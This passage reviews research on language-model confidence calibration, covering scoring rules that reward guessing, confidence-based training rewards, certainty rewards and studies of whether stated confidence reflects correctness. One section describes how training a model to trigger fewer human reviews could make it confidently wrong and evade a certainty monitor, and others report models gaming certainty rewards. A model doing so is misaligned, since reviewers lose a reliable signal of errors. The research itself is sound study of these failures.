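Post-training also affects whether a model answers at all. Kalai and colleagues trace this to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing whenever the guess has any chance of being right. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday earns about 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine scored answers only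 as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

The remedy they propose is to charge for errors. If an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of *t* = 0.75, an error costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and the model should give it. An answer with a 70% chance earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, and the model should abstain. At exactly 75% the choice makes no difference. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which is a slip. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure of 3.

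The same arithmetic applies when the score is a training reward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier methods that trained models with a fixed penalty for errors. The penalty determines how confident a model must be for answering to increase its expected reward. With a penalty of 1, it must be more than 50% confident.

A 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues shows how the usual scoring discourages caution. They tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions. In one version, a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% of all questions to 14%, but also lowered correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who compares models by accuracy alone would reject the change.

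When the researchers then stated the scoring rules in the prompt, the models abstained more often as the penalty for errors rose, but not often enough. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so always abstaining would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

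When a model guesses instead of answering "I don't know", the user loses the plainest warning. Guessing does not in itself damage the other confidence signals, since repeated guesses at a birthday will still disagree.

### Loss of calibration and loss of discrimination

All of these causes can make confidence too high, but many of the results above do not show whether confidence also gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, report ECE and the Brier score but not AUROC. Both measures got worse, but poorer calibration alone can raise the Brier score.

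*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) suggests that confidence can still help separate correct answers from wrong ones after post-training. The chat models' answer probabilities did not match their accuracy, but they tended to be higher when the answer was correct. GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate model in the study, had an average AUROC of 0.86. More accurate models had higher AUROCs but were no better calibrated. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) likewise found almost no correlation between ECE and AUROC across models (−0.147).

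Three studies from 2026 measured AUROC before and after a particular kind of training. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and Xie and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. All three starting models had already been post-trained, so the figures show the effect of further post-training.

| Study | Training | Confidence signal | AUROC before | AUROC after |
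|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Rewards for correct answers | Token probabilities | 0.776 | 0.749 |
| Ma and colleagues | Rewards for correct answers | Stated confidence | 0.609 | 0.532 |
| Xie and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Answer probability or a form of P(True) | 0.806 | 0.809 |
| Xie and colleagues | DPO | Answer probability or a form of P(True) | 0.806 | 0.785 |
| Li and colleagues | Rewards for correct answers | Token probabilities before reasoning | 0.594 | 0.320 |

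The first row again averages the five tests, since the paper's summary row gives 0.796 for the starting model. Discrimination changed little for the token probabilities in that row and for the signals that Xie and colleagues used. Stated confidence discriminated weakly at first and got worse on all five mathematics tests, ending little better than chance.

Li and colleagues measured how sharply the model's probabilities favoured a few tokens just before it began to reason, and tested whether this predicted which problems it would solve. After post-training, the AUROC was 0.320, meaning that the model was usually more certain at the start of problems it got wrong than at the start of problems it solved.

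Yet the same training made confidence over the finished reasoning a useful signal. Li and colleagues had each model attempt every problem many times, then took a vote among either all the attempts or the 10% with the highest average confidence over that reasoning. For the model trained on correct answers, restricting the vote to the most confident attempts raised accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%. For the starting model, it made almost no difference (46.2% and 46.4%). Two of the four tests were editions of a competition with only 30 problems each, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the contrast shows that one kind of training can make confidence a worse signal at one point in an answer and a better one at another.

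### When post-training helps

Some post-training improves a model's confidence estimates. Xie and colleagues also trained their model on examples, using the same log loss as pretraining and the same data as for the other two methods. Its average AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and its ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034. For the open-ended tasks, the examples included correct answers that the model itself had written. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the damage from that training was at least partly reversible. This fits Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral models, in which calibration suffered much more after DPO than after training on examples.

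Stated confidence may also escape some of the damage to probabilities, but this is not a safe assumption for current models. A 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their answer probabilities. Newer studies often find the opposite. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models in chat format about each answer option, the stated percentages had an average ECE of 0.61, compared with 0.29 for P(True). Ma and colleagues also found that stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probabilities, both before and after they trained the models.

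Reasoning models are another exception. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that they stated better-calibrated confidence than chat models, and that their calibration improved as the reasoning went on. Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning, was much better calibrated with it. Chat models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. These models had no extra training, so the benefit seems to come from a model working through the problem before stating its confidence, not from the rewards that taught reasoning models to do so.

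## Training models on their own confidence reports

Ordinary rewards score only the answer, so a model isn't penalized for sounding too sure. Developers can also make confidence part of the reward. Some methods compare the model's confidence with whether its answer was marked correct, and others with how consistently it answers the same question. A few reward certainty itself, without checking it against anything.

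### Rewarding confidence that matches the truth

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to answer a question and then state its confidence *c*. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (c - y)^2 .$$

This is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has a chance *q* of being right, the average reward is

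$$q - \bigl[(c-q)^2 + q(1-q)\bigr] = q^2 - (c-q)^2 .$$

The subtracted square is zero when *c* equals *q*, so a truthful report always gets the highest average reward. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, it averages 0.36 by reporting 60%, 0.20 by reporting 100% and 0 by reporting 0%. The average reward for a truthful report is *q*², which grows with *q*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

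The reward must include the point for correctness. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model could maximize its reward by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in them. Each such answer would score 0, while a truthful report of 60% confidence scores −0.24 on average.

Adding the point does not fix every proper scoring rule. With the log score, a truthful report of 60% earns an average of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer. Damani and colleagues attribute this to the log score's unlimited penalty, and show that a similar reward can be built from any proper scoring rule with a bounded penalty.

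For their main experiment, they used Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. They also trained a copy of the model for correct answers alone, and tested everything on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

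| Test | Reward used in training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | Correct answers | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Correct answers and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Six new datasets | None (base model) | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Six new datasets | Correct answers | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six new datasets | Correct answers and confidence | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

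On HotpotQA, the confidence reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one point. On new datasets, the model's confidence ranked answers almost as well, but it was less well calibrated. The expected calibration error (ECE) there was 0.21, less than half that of ordinary training, but confidence and accuracy still differed by 21 percentage points on average. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

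The improvement came mostly from the reward, not the instructions. When Damani and colleagues merely told the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before reporting it, its expected calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the log score without giving the model an incentive to answer wrongly. The model first writes an answer, then states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training keeps the answer fixed and adjusts only the confidence. For Llama 3 8B on trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%.

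The trivia-trained model's confidence reports also improved on medical exam questions, where ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64, but ECE stayed at about 0.29. An internal probe trained on the same trivia was slightly better calibrated on trivia than the trained reports, with an ECE of 0.019, but its ECE on CommonsenseQA was 0.48. The trained reports therefore transferred to other kinds of questions better than the probe did, at least in this comparison.

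In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), one model's ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 after training and its Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166, while its accuracy stayed close to 35%. The trained model's confidence reports must separate right answers from wrong ones, because reporting 35% for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.23. The lower ECE alone would not show this, since a model can also lower its ECE by reporting its overall accuracy every time.

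### Why the reports bunch together

The reward favours the truthful number, but a model can learn this only if it sometimes reports that number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three open models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the reported confidences were below 50%, and wrong answers got the same few high values as right ones.

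Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earned more than average among the responses a model has just produced. If the model gives confidence value *i* with probability π*ᵢ*, and that value earns *uᵢ* on average, the push towards it is

$$\pi_i \,(u_i - \bar{u}),$$

where *ū* is the average reward over all the values. Take a question the model has a 30% chance of getting right. Suppose it reports 90% in 98 out of 100 attempts and 30% in the other two. The Brier penalty averages 0.57 for the report of 90% and 0.21 for the report of 30%, so the truthful report is far better. But the push towards it is only 0.007. If the model gave the two reports equally often, the push would be 0.09, about 13 times as strong. In a batch of eight attempts, there is also an 85% chance that nobody sees the truthful report at all.

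Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with Damani and colleagues' reward, and the final model had an average AUROC of 0.82 on eight mathematics tests, compared with 0.72 for the starting model. Their conclusion that the model had not learned to tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore too strong. They based it on the training period, when ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and inferred that the model was shifting between a few dominant confidence values to match its average accuracy. Bunching around a few values seems to limit the improvement without preventing it. It was still visible when they compared an easier and a harder mathematics test, where accuracy differed by 39% and average confidence by only 10%.

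Their remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers collect 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one. The targets separate right responses from wrong ones while still averaging 60%, the model's accuracy on that question.

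Many questions are so easy or so hard that all 50 responses get the same mark, so 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%. The researchers therefore drew equal numbers of examples for every target value. They also trained the model on the confidence reports from all the responses, but on the reasoning from only the correct ones, so that it could learn to doubt a wrong answer without learning to reproduce it.

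They tested this preparation with five reinforcement learning methods, including the two described above, on eight mathematics tests and eight general ones. Average ECE and AUROC improved for every method on both groups. With Damani and colleagues' reward, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. On the general tests, which were unlike the training data, ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18 and AUROC rose only from 0.69 to 0.71.

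Without the reinforcement learning, the preparation cut ECE on the general tests from 0.47 to 0.25, but AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61. Reported confidence on these tests became lower on average and less useful for finding errors.

### Training reports to match the model's consistency

Answers marked right or wrong are expensive, and for many questions none exist. Without them, a developer can still ask the model the same question several times and train it to state confidence that matches how often its answers agree.

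*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "faithful calibration", the match between a model's stated confidence and how consistently it would make the same statement, from "factual calibration", the match between stated confidence and accuracy. The paper's model attaches a confidence value to each sentence it writes. The researchers estimate the model's consistency on that statement and count the value as faithful if it is close enough to the estimate.

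In the "metacognitive" part, the model also predicts what share of its confidence values will be faithful. Among responses that are more faithful than average, training gives extra weight to those with more accurate predictions. If the true share is 80%, a prediction of 80% doubles the weight of the faithfulness reward, while a prediction of 30% multiplies it by 1.75. The full reward also includes correctness and factual calibration, because training for faithfulness alone can damage both.

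After training, Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness score on ten datasets rose from 0.54 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.61, even with a prompt designed to help. The score measures how well a model's reports fit its own behaviour, so a higher score doesn't mean that its answers deserve more trust. GPT-5 answered 69% of the questions correctly, while the trained Qwen3-8B answered 57% correctly.

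If a model repeats a popular misconception in nine out of ten attempts and reports 90% confidence in it, the report exactly matches how often the model gives that answer, but the answer is still wrong.

The real data show signs of a trade-off. For Llama 3.1 8B, the self-assessment step raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84. But a Brier score comparing the model's consistency with the truth worsened from 0.20 to 0.26, which was still better than the 0.33 before training. Liu and colleagues write that better self-assessment does not replace verification.

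A model can also meet a consistency target perfectly by giving the same answer to every question with 100% confidence. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* for training models to be consistent, but they too would keep a term tied to true answers or outside rewards to prevent this.

Training a model to match its stated confidence to its answer probability has the same weakness. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (2025) does this with DPO. It brought the two closer for Gemma 2 9B, with mixed effects on accuracy across models. The paper notes that the method helps most when the answer probability is the better calibrated of the two. The answer probability often isn't well calibrated after post-training, and the stated confidence would then inherit its errors.

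Some methods that set out from consistency bring the truth back in. CogAlign, which Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Sampling to Cognition*, samples ten answers, marks them and groups the wrong ones by meaning. If some answers are right, the target confidence is the share that are right, plus a bonus if the others are scattered. If none is right and the model never abstains, the target is

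$$0.25 \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{entropy of the wrong answers}}{\log 10}\right).$$

If a model's ten answers are all wrong, its target confidence is 0% when they are all different and 25% when they are identical. The idea is that repeating an error shows confidence in it, which the model's report should reflect. This is backwards for a user who wants warning of errors, because a model that is right once and repeats one wrong answer nine times gets a target of 10%, lower than a model that repeats the same error all ten times.

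Even so, CogAlign worked fairly well. Li, He and colleagues report that, across two models and six datasets, average ECE fell from 0.254 to 0.064 and AUROC rose from 0.565 to 0.673. On its two training datasets, CogAlign also did better than the same method using the plain share of right answers as its target. The odd treatment of repeated errors can add at most 25 percentage points to CogAlign's target, which otherwise depends mainly on marked answers.

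A preregistered experiment shows that such training can fail. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) started with the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. Its stated confidence was near the maximum for 98% of trivia answers and had an AUROC of 0.554. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set the target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

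The plan was to train the model only on questions where its most common answer was right, so that it would not learn false answers. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all the examples of low confidence. After training on the remaining data, the model reported 95% confidence regardless of the question. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The preregistered rule for this outcome was to stop.

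Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, as an exploratory test. The reports now separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at chance. But almost every report was either 5% or 95%, in nearly equal numbers. Answers given 95% confidence were right 77% of the time, and those given 5% were right 22% of the time, so the reports were still about 18 percentage points too extreme at both ends. Accuracy was again more than seven points below its starting level.

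### Rewarding certainty without marked answers

Other researchers reward confidence directly, hoping that a model will reason better if training strengthens the answers it is already sure of. One such reward is low entropy: the model earns more when its probability at each token is concentrated on a few options. Another is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from treating every token in the vocabulary *V* alike:

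$$-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \log\bigl(|V|\,p(v)\bigr),$$

averaged over the tokens of the response. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score about 2.1. Neither reward depends on whether the final answer is right.

Such a reward can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model considers two answers to each question and gives one of them 60% and the other 40%. If its favourite is right on 80% of the questions, a single attempt is right 56% of the time:

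$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56 .$$

Training for certainty moves all the probability to the favourite answer, which raises accuracy to 80% without teaching the model any new facts. But every answer the model gives now has a probability of 100%, so the AUROC of the answer probability falls from 0.79 to 0.5. On a fifth of the questions, the model assigns that 100% to a wrong answer. If the favourite had been right on only 40% of the questions, accuracy would have fallen from 48% to 40%.

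The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives similar conditions for success. The model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the questions at hand. These conditions often hold at first. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports that rewarding low entropy alone improved results on five mathematics and science tests, but warns that the method can "fail catastrophically" when a model is confidently wrong.

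*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced self-certainty as a reward. Directly maximizing it raised accuracy at first but made the model collapse as training continued. A gentler version called Intuitor, which compares the self-certainty of several responses to the same question, remained stable in those experiments.

Training did not remain stable in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). All three small models improved and then got worse. In the reported runs for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, self-certainty kept rising while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero.

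The early gains can be large. At the best point in training, Intuitor had raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 12 tests from 24.0% to 34.5%. But the researchers found that point by checking accuracy on problems with known answers, which the reward was supposed to make unnecessary.

Lu and colleagues propose a stricter comparison. They rank the tokens of each response by certainty and compare responses at several levels, from the most certain tokens to the least. By default, a response earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the responses it is compared with across enough levels. The same model finished training with 39.2% accuracy, compared with 36.1% when trained with correct answers. For Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was only 1.5 points. These results show that a more selective certainty reward can preserve accuracy for longer, but not that it keeps certainty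 informative.

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems with four different certainty rewards, and with an ordinary reward for passing test cases. With one entropy reward, the model reached 16.6% accuracy after 30 training steps, compared with 15.4% after 100 steps with the ordinary reward. Accuracy did not keep improving with any of the certainty rewards, and the model trained on self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

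The models increased the reward without solving more problems by writing shorter responses. By step 100, the average length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, compared with about 5,300 under the ordinary reward. Working through a hard problem involves uncertain steps, so leaving them out raises average certainty. The models also repeated themselves more.

Jin and colleagues found that training on self-certainty raised certainty for both right and wrong solutions, making it less useful for telling them apart. This supports the prediction that rewarding certainty regardless of correctness weakens the link between confidence and accuracy. However, the certainty reward replaced the reward for correct programs instead of being added to it, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding certainty.

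### When a monitored signal becomes a target

These experiments are also relevant to a company that sends answers with low token certainty to a human reviewer, then trains its model to need fewer reviews. The training could reduce reviews by making the model more accurate, or by making it more certain of all its answers, including wrong ones.

Jin and colleagues trained models with a reward for certainty and no check on the answers, and the models became more certain but worse at solving problems. Switching to a related signal would not have helped a reviewer. Whichever of the four certainty measures the researchers rewarded, self-certainty rose from about 24 to between 31 and 36, and response entropy fell by at least 80%. Both hardly changed under the ordinary reward. All four measures come from the same token probabilities, so training on one distorts the others.

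A model's stated confidence can stay informative even when it is a training target. Damani et al. and Bani-Harouni et al. trained models directly on stated confidence and made it more informative, because their rewards compared each report with an answer marked right or wrong. Neither study tested a model rewarded for avoiding review.

Jin and colleagues recommend using verifiable rewards, or rewarding certainty only early in training. A developer who rewards certainty needs marked answers from outside the training data to notice when certainty stops tracking accuracy, because the certainty score keeps improving even then. None of these experiments rewarded a model for the output of an internal probe, so they do not show whether a probe would fail in the same way.

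## Whether stated confidence estimates correctness or willingness to commit

When a model answers "Thomas Jefferson" and adds "90%", most people read the number as an estimate of the chance that the answer is right. It could instead reflect how likely the model is to give that answer to a user when it could say "I don't know". These interpretations can be called the correctness reading and the commitment reading.

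Estimated correctness and willingness to commit often agree, since a sensible model commits to answers that are likely to be right. They differ when a model would commit to an answer despite weak evidence for it. High stated confidence should reassure a user looking for errors only if it estimates correctness.

### A test in two stages

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked whether stated confidence better predicts that an answer is right or that the model will later stand by it. In the first stage, a model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence in the answer with one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", or with a number from 0 to 100. Neither request mentions withholding answers. In the second stage, the model sees the question and its answer again and chooses whether to send the answer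 to an imaginary user or replace it with "I don't know".

Four models did this without written reasoning: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B. They answered a four-option version of SimpleQA and ten-option science and mathematics questions from a test called MMLU-Pro. Kumaran also recorded the probability of each chosen option, after temperature scaling on separate questions. The main measure compares two AUROCs for the same answers:

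$$\text{gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}} .$$

The AUROC for abstention is the chance that an answer the model later sends has higher confidence than one it later withholds.

| Signal | AUROC for correctness | Gap, range | Gap, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated answer probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |
| Stated confidence, phrases | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
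| Stated confidence, numbers | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |

The median for numbers leaves out Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, which reported 100 for more than 98% of its answers.

Answer probability predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, and it predicted abstention about as well as it predicted correctness. Stated confidence only weakly separated right answers from wrong ones, but it was clearly better at predicting abstention. Abstention was still somewhat related to correctness, since in all eight combinations of model and dataset the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 22 percentage points.

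The second-stage prompt urged caution and warned that some questions had no correct option. Without that warning, GPT-4o withheld 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but the gaps for stated confidence remained across the models.

### Whether a simple cut-off explains the gap

Stated confidence that estimates correctness can produce the same gap. If a model's stated confidence is perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 100%, its AUROC for correctness is 0.83, because some answers at 80% are wrong and some at 20% are right. If the model also withholds every answer below 30%, its AUROC for abstention is 1, because the cut-off exactly separates the withheld answers from the rest. The gap is 0.17, close to the average of 0.16 that Kumaran found across all the tests of stated confidence.

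Models do seem to abstain in roughly this way. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave models four options plus a fifth for abstaining. They then predicted abstention from the confidence they had measured earlier, when the fifth option was absent:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_C \times \text{confidence} + \beta_D \times \text{difficulty}).$$

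Since β*_C* is negative, abstention becomes less likely as confidence rises. The model's implied cut-off is the confidence level at which it has a 50% chance of abstaining. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as other explanations, such as how easily a search would have turned up relevant information. The study also used steering in Gemma 3 27B, which means adding a chosen list of numbers to the model's activations while it runs. The list was the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence questions. Gemma abstained less when this list was added and more when it was subtracted.

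Kumaran therefore needed to distinguish between two accounts of stated confidence. It could be evidence about correctness plus random noise, or the same evidence plus a commitment component unrelated to correctness. In both accounts, the model withholds an answer when the total falls below a cut-off.

Kumaran used the answer probability as a proxy for the evidence, fitted a straight line predicting stated confidence from it, and kept the residual, which is stated confidence minus the line's prediction. If the line predicts 80% for an answer with a probability of 70%, and the model states 90%, the residual is +10 points. Kumaran reasoned that if the residual reflects commitment, it should predict whether the model abstains but not whether its answer is correct, and if it is noise, it should predict neither.

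When confidence was stated in phrases, the part of it that answer probability did not account for predicted abstention in all eight combinations, with a median AUROC of 0.64. It predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). The part of answer probability that stated confidence did not account for predicted both correctness (0.69) and abstention (0.63).

This test does not settle the question, because noise can also predict abstention without predicting correctness. Noise would predict neither only if it affected the reported confidence but not the decision to answer. In Kumaran's account, the model applies its cut-off to the noisy total, so the noise helps determine which answers the model withholds. Suppose that evidence and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, and that the model withholds the half of its answers with the lowest totals. The noise alone then predicts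 abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5, although this model has no commitment component. The two accounts are mathematically the same and differ only in the name of the added term.

The residual rules out an error in the written number alone, because the same influence also shows up in the separate decision to abstain. Stated confidence and abstention share a factor that the answer probability doesn't capture and that doesn't help identify right answers. This factor could be readiness to commit, or it could be a mistaken estimate of the odds, for example if a familiar name makes an answer seem likelier than it is.

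A sharper test would change the reasons for committing to an answer without changing the evidence, for instance by raising the penalty for an error. Readiness to commit should then fall, but an estimate of correctness should stay the same. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 and found no significant change in stated confidence, as the correctness reading predicts. But the models' decisions about whether to answer did not change significantly either, so their readiness to commit may not have changed, and stated confidence could still reflect it.

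The same experiment shows that models can state useful confidence estimates and still make poor decisions. At high penalties, the models lost far more than they would have if someone had used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain. Kalai and colleagues found that models abstained more as the penalty rose, though not enough, so not all models are indifferent to risk.

### Reasoning models

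Kumaran repeated the experiment with four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash preview, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with reasoning switched on. The models were also tested on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions with free-form answers, and on a difficult part of the graduate-level SuperGPQA, both harder than the earlier tests. Each model could see its earlier reasoning when rating its answer and choosing whether to send it. The gap for stated confidence was positive in 15 of 16 combinations, with a median of +0.16.

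The comparison with answer probability is weaker here. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it down, so the probability is often close to 100% whether or not the answer is right. For SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, Kumaran tried to catch the model before it had fully settled by cutting the reasoning off after 95% of its length and asking for the current answer. Only seven combinations had usable probabilities, and in four of them stated confidence was the better guide to correctness. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.54 for answer probability.

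The stand-in for the evidence is so poor that the residual still contains much of the information about correctness in stated confidence. The residual therefore cannot isolate a commitment component in these models. Stated confidence may be the best guide to correctness available to a user of a reasoning model, although it predicts abstention even better than it predicts correctness.

### Activations after the answer

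Kumaran also trained probes on the activations of Gemma 4 31B at the token just after its answer, before any mention of abstaining. A probe for whether the answer was right reached an AUROC of 0.66, while a probe for whether Gemma would later withhold it reached 0.94. The figures for Gemma 3 27B were 0.64 and 0.95.

At the end of the question, the same two probes reached only 0.53 and 0.68 in Gemma 4. Kumaran concludes that the decision signal emerges largely after the model commits to an answer. But the answer options come after the question, so some of the increase may come from reading them.

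The difference between 0.66 and 0.94 is not enough to establish the commitment reading, because the model's later choice is easier to predict than whether its answer is right. The choice is the model's own output, computed from almost the same text, so much of what determines it should already be in the activations. Whether the answer is right depends on facts that the model may never have learned. A model whose confidence did estimate correctness, but from poor information, would show the same contrast.

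Steering gives more direct evidence. Kumaran found the direction in Gemma 4's activations that separates high stated confidence from low, and removed the part it shares with the corresponding direction for answer probability. Kumaran then added the rest to the activations while Gemma was choosing between A and B. Steering towards low confidence increased abstention. Steering towards high confidence reduced it slightly, perhaps because Gemma abstained only 15% of the time without steering.

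So an internal state connected with stated confidence can change what this model commits to. The direction for answer probability also changed abstention, even without the part it shares with the direction for stated confidence, so commitment depends on more than the state behind the stated number. Kumaran did not try this in Gemma 3, where the two directions overlapped too much to separate.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

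Stated confidence may also be poor because the model has good information about its accuracy but fails to use it when it writes the number. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue this in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, based on 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from three families.

Models answered each question 50 times, and a probe was trained to predict the share of right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy grouped into bins. On test questions, such probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy. Similar probes for stated confidence explained up to 85% of its variation.

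The two probes use almost unrelated directions. Miao and Ungar measured the cosine similarity between the probes' weights, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones, and found it was below 0.04 in every layer. They also compared sets of ten directions for each quantity, and the average angle between the sets was about the same as between random sets.

Two probes at a right angle can still have related outputs, because the angle describes only which activations each probe reads. If two activations always rise and fall together, a probe that reads only one is at a right angle to a probe that reads only the other, but both give the same ranking.

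Miao and Ungar also compared two ways of asking for confidence. One asked the model only to rate its chance of solving a problem, and the other asked it to rate its chance and solve the problem in the same prompt. For each, they computed a confidence direction, which is the average difference in activations between high and low confidence, and an accuracy direction, computed the same way from high and low accuracy. When the model only rated its chance, the two directions were weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it also had to solve the problem, they pointed in opposing directions, with a similarity as low as −0.63.

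They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem gets treated as confidence. Their set-up makes that explanation doubtful, because the joint prompt asked for the rating before the solution, and the activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Written reasoning therefore cannot have caused the reversal, though the request for a solution may have. The result is a reason to ask for the rating separately, but it doesn't show that reasoning damages confidence.

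For each mathematics problem, Miao and Ungar steered the model's stated confidence towards the probe's estimate of its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral 7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen2.5-7B. Because they had trained the probe on graded answers, these results show that an outsider can extract information about accuracy from the activations, but not whether the model could have corrected its confidence unaided.

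### Where the stated number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that a model works out its confidence as it finishes an answer and retrieves the result later, rather than working it out only when someone asks. The evidence comes mostly from Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions.

The experiments focused on the line break right after the answer. A model processes text in order, so its activations at that point cannot depend on the later request for a rating. In one experiment, copying the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered stated confidence, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. The opposite swap raised stated confidence, and swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.

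They also blocked the model from attending to particular tokens just before it wrote its rating. With a short prompt, blocking the line break changed about 21% of the ratings. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no special effect, perhaps because the information had already spread to the tokens in between.

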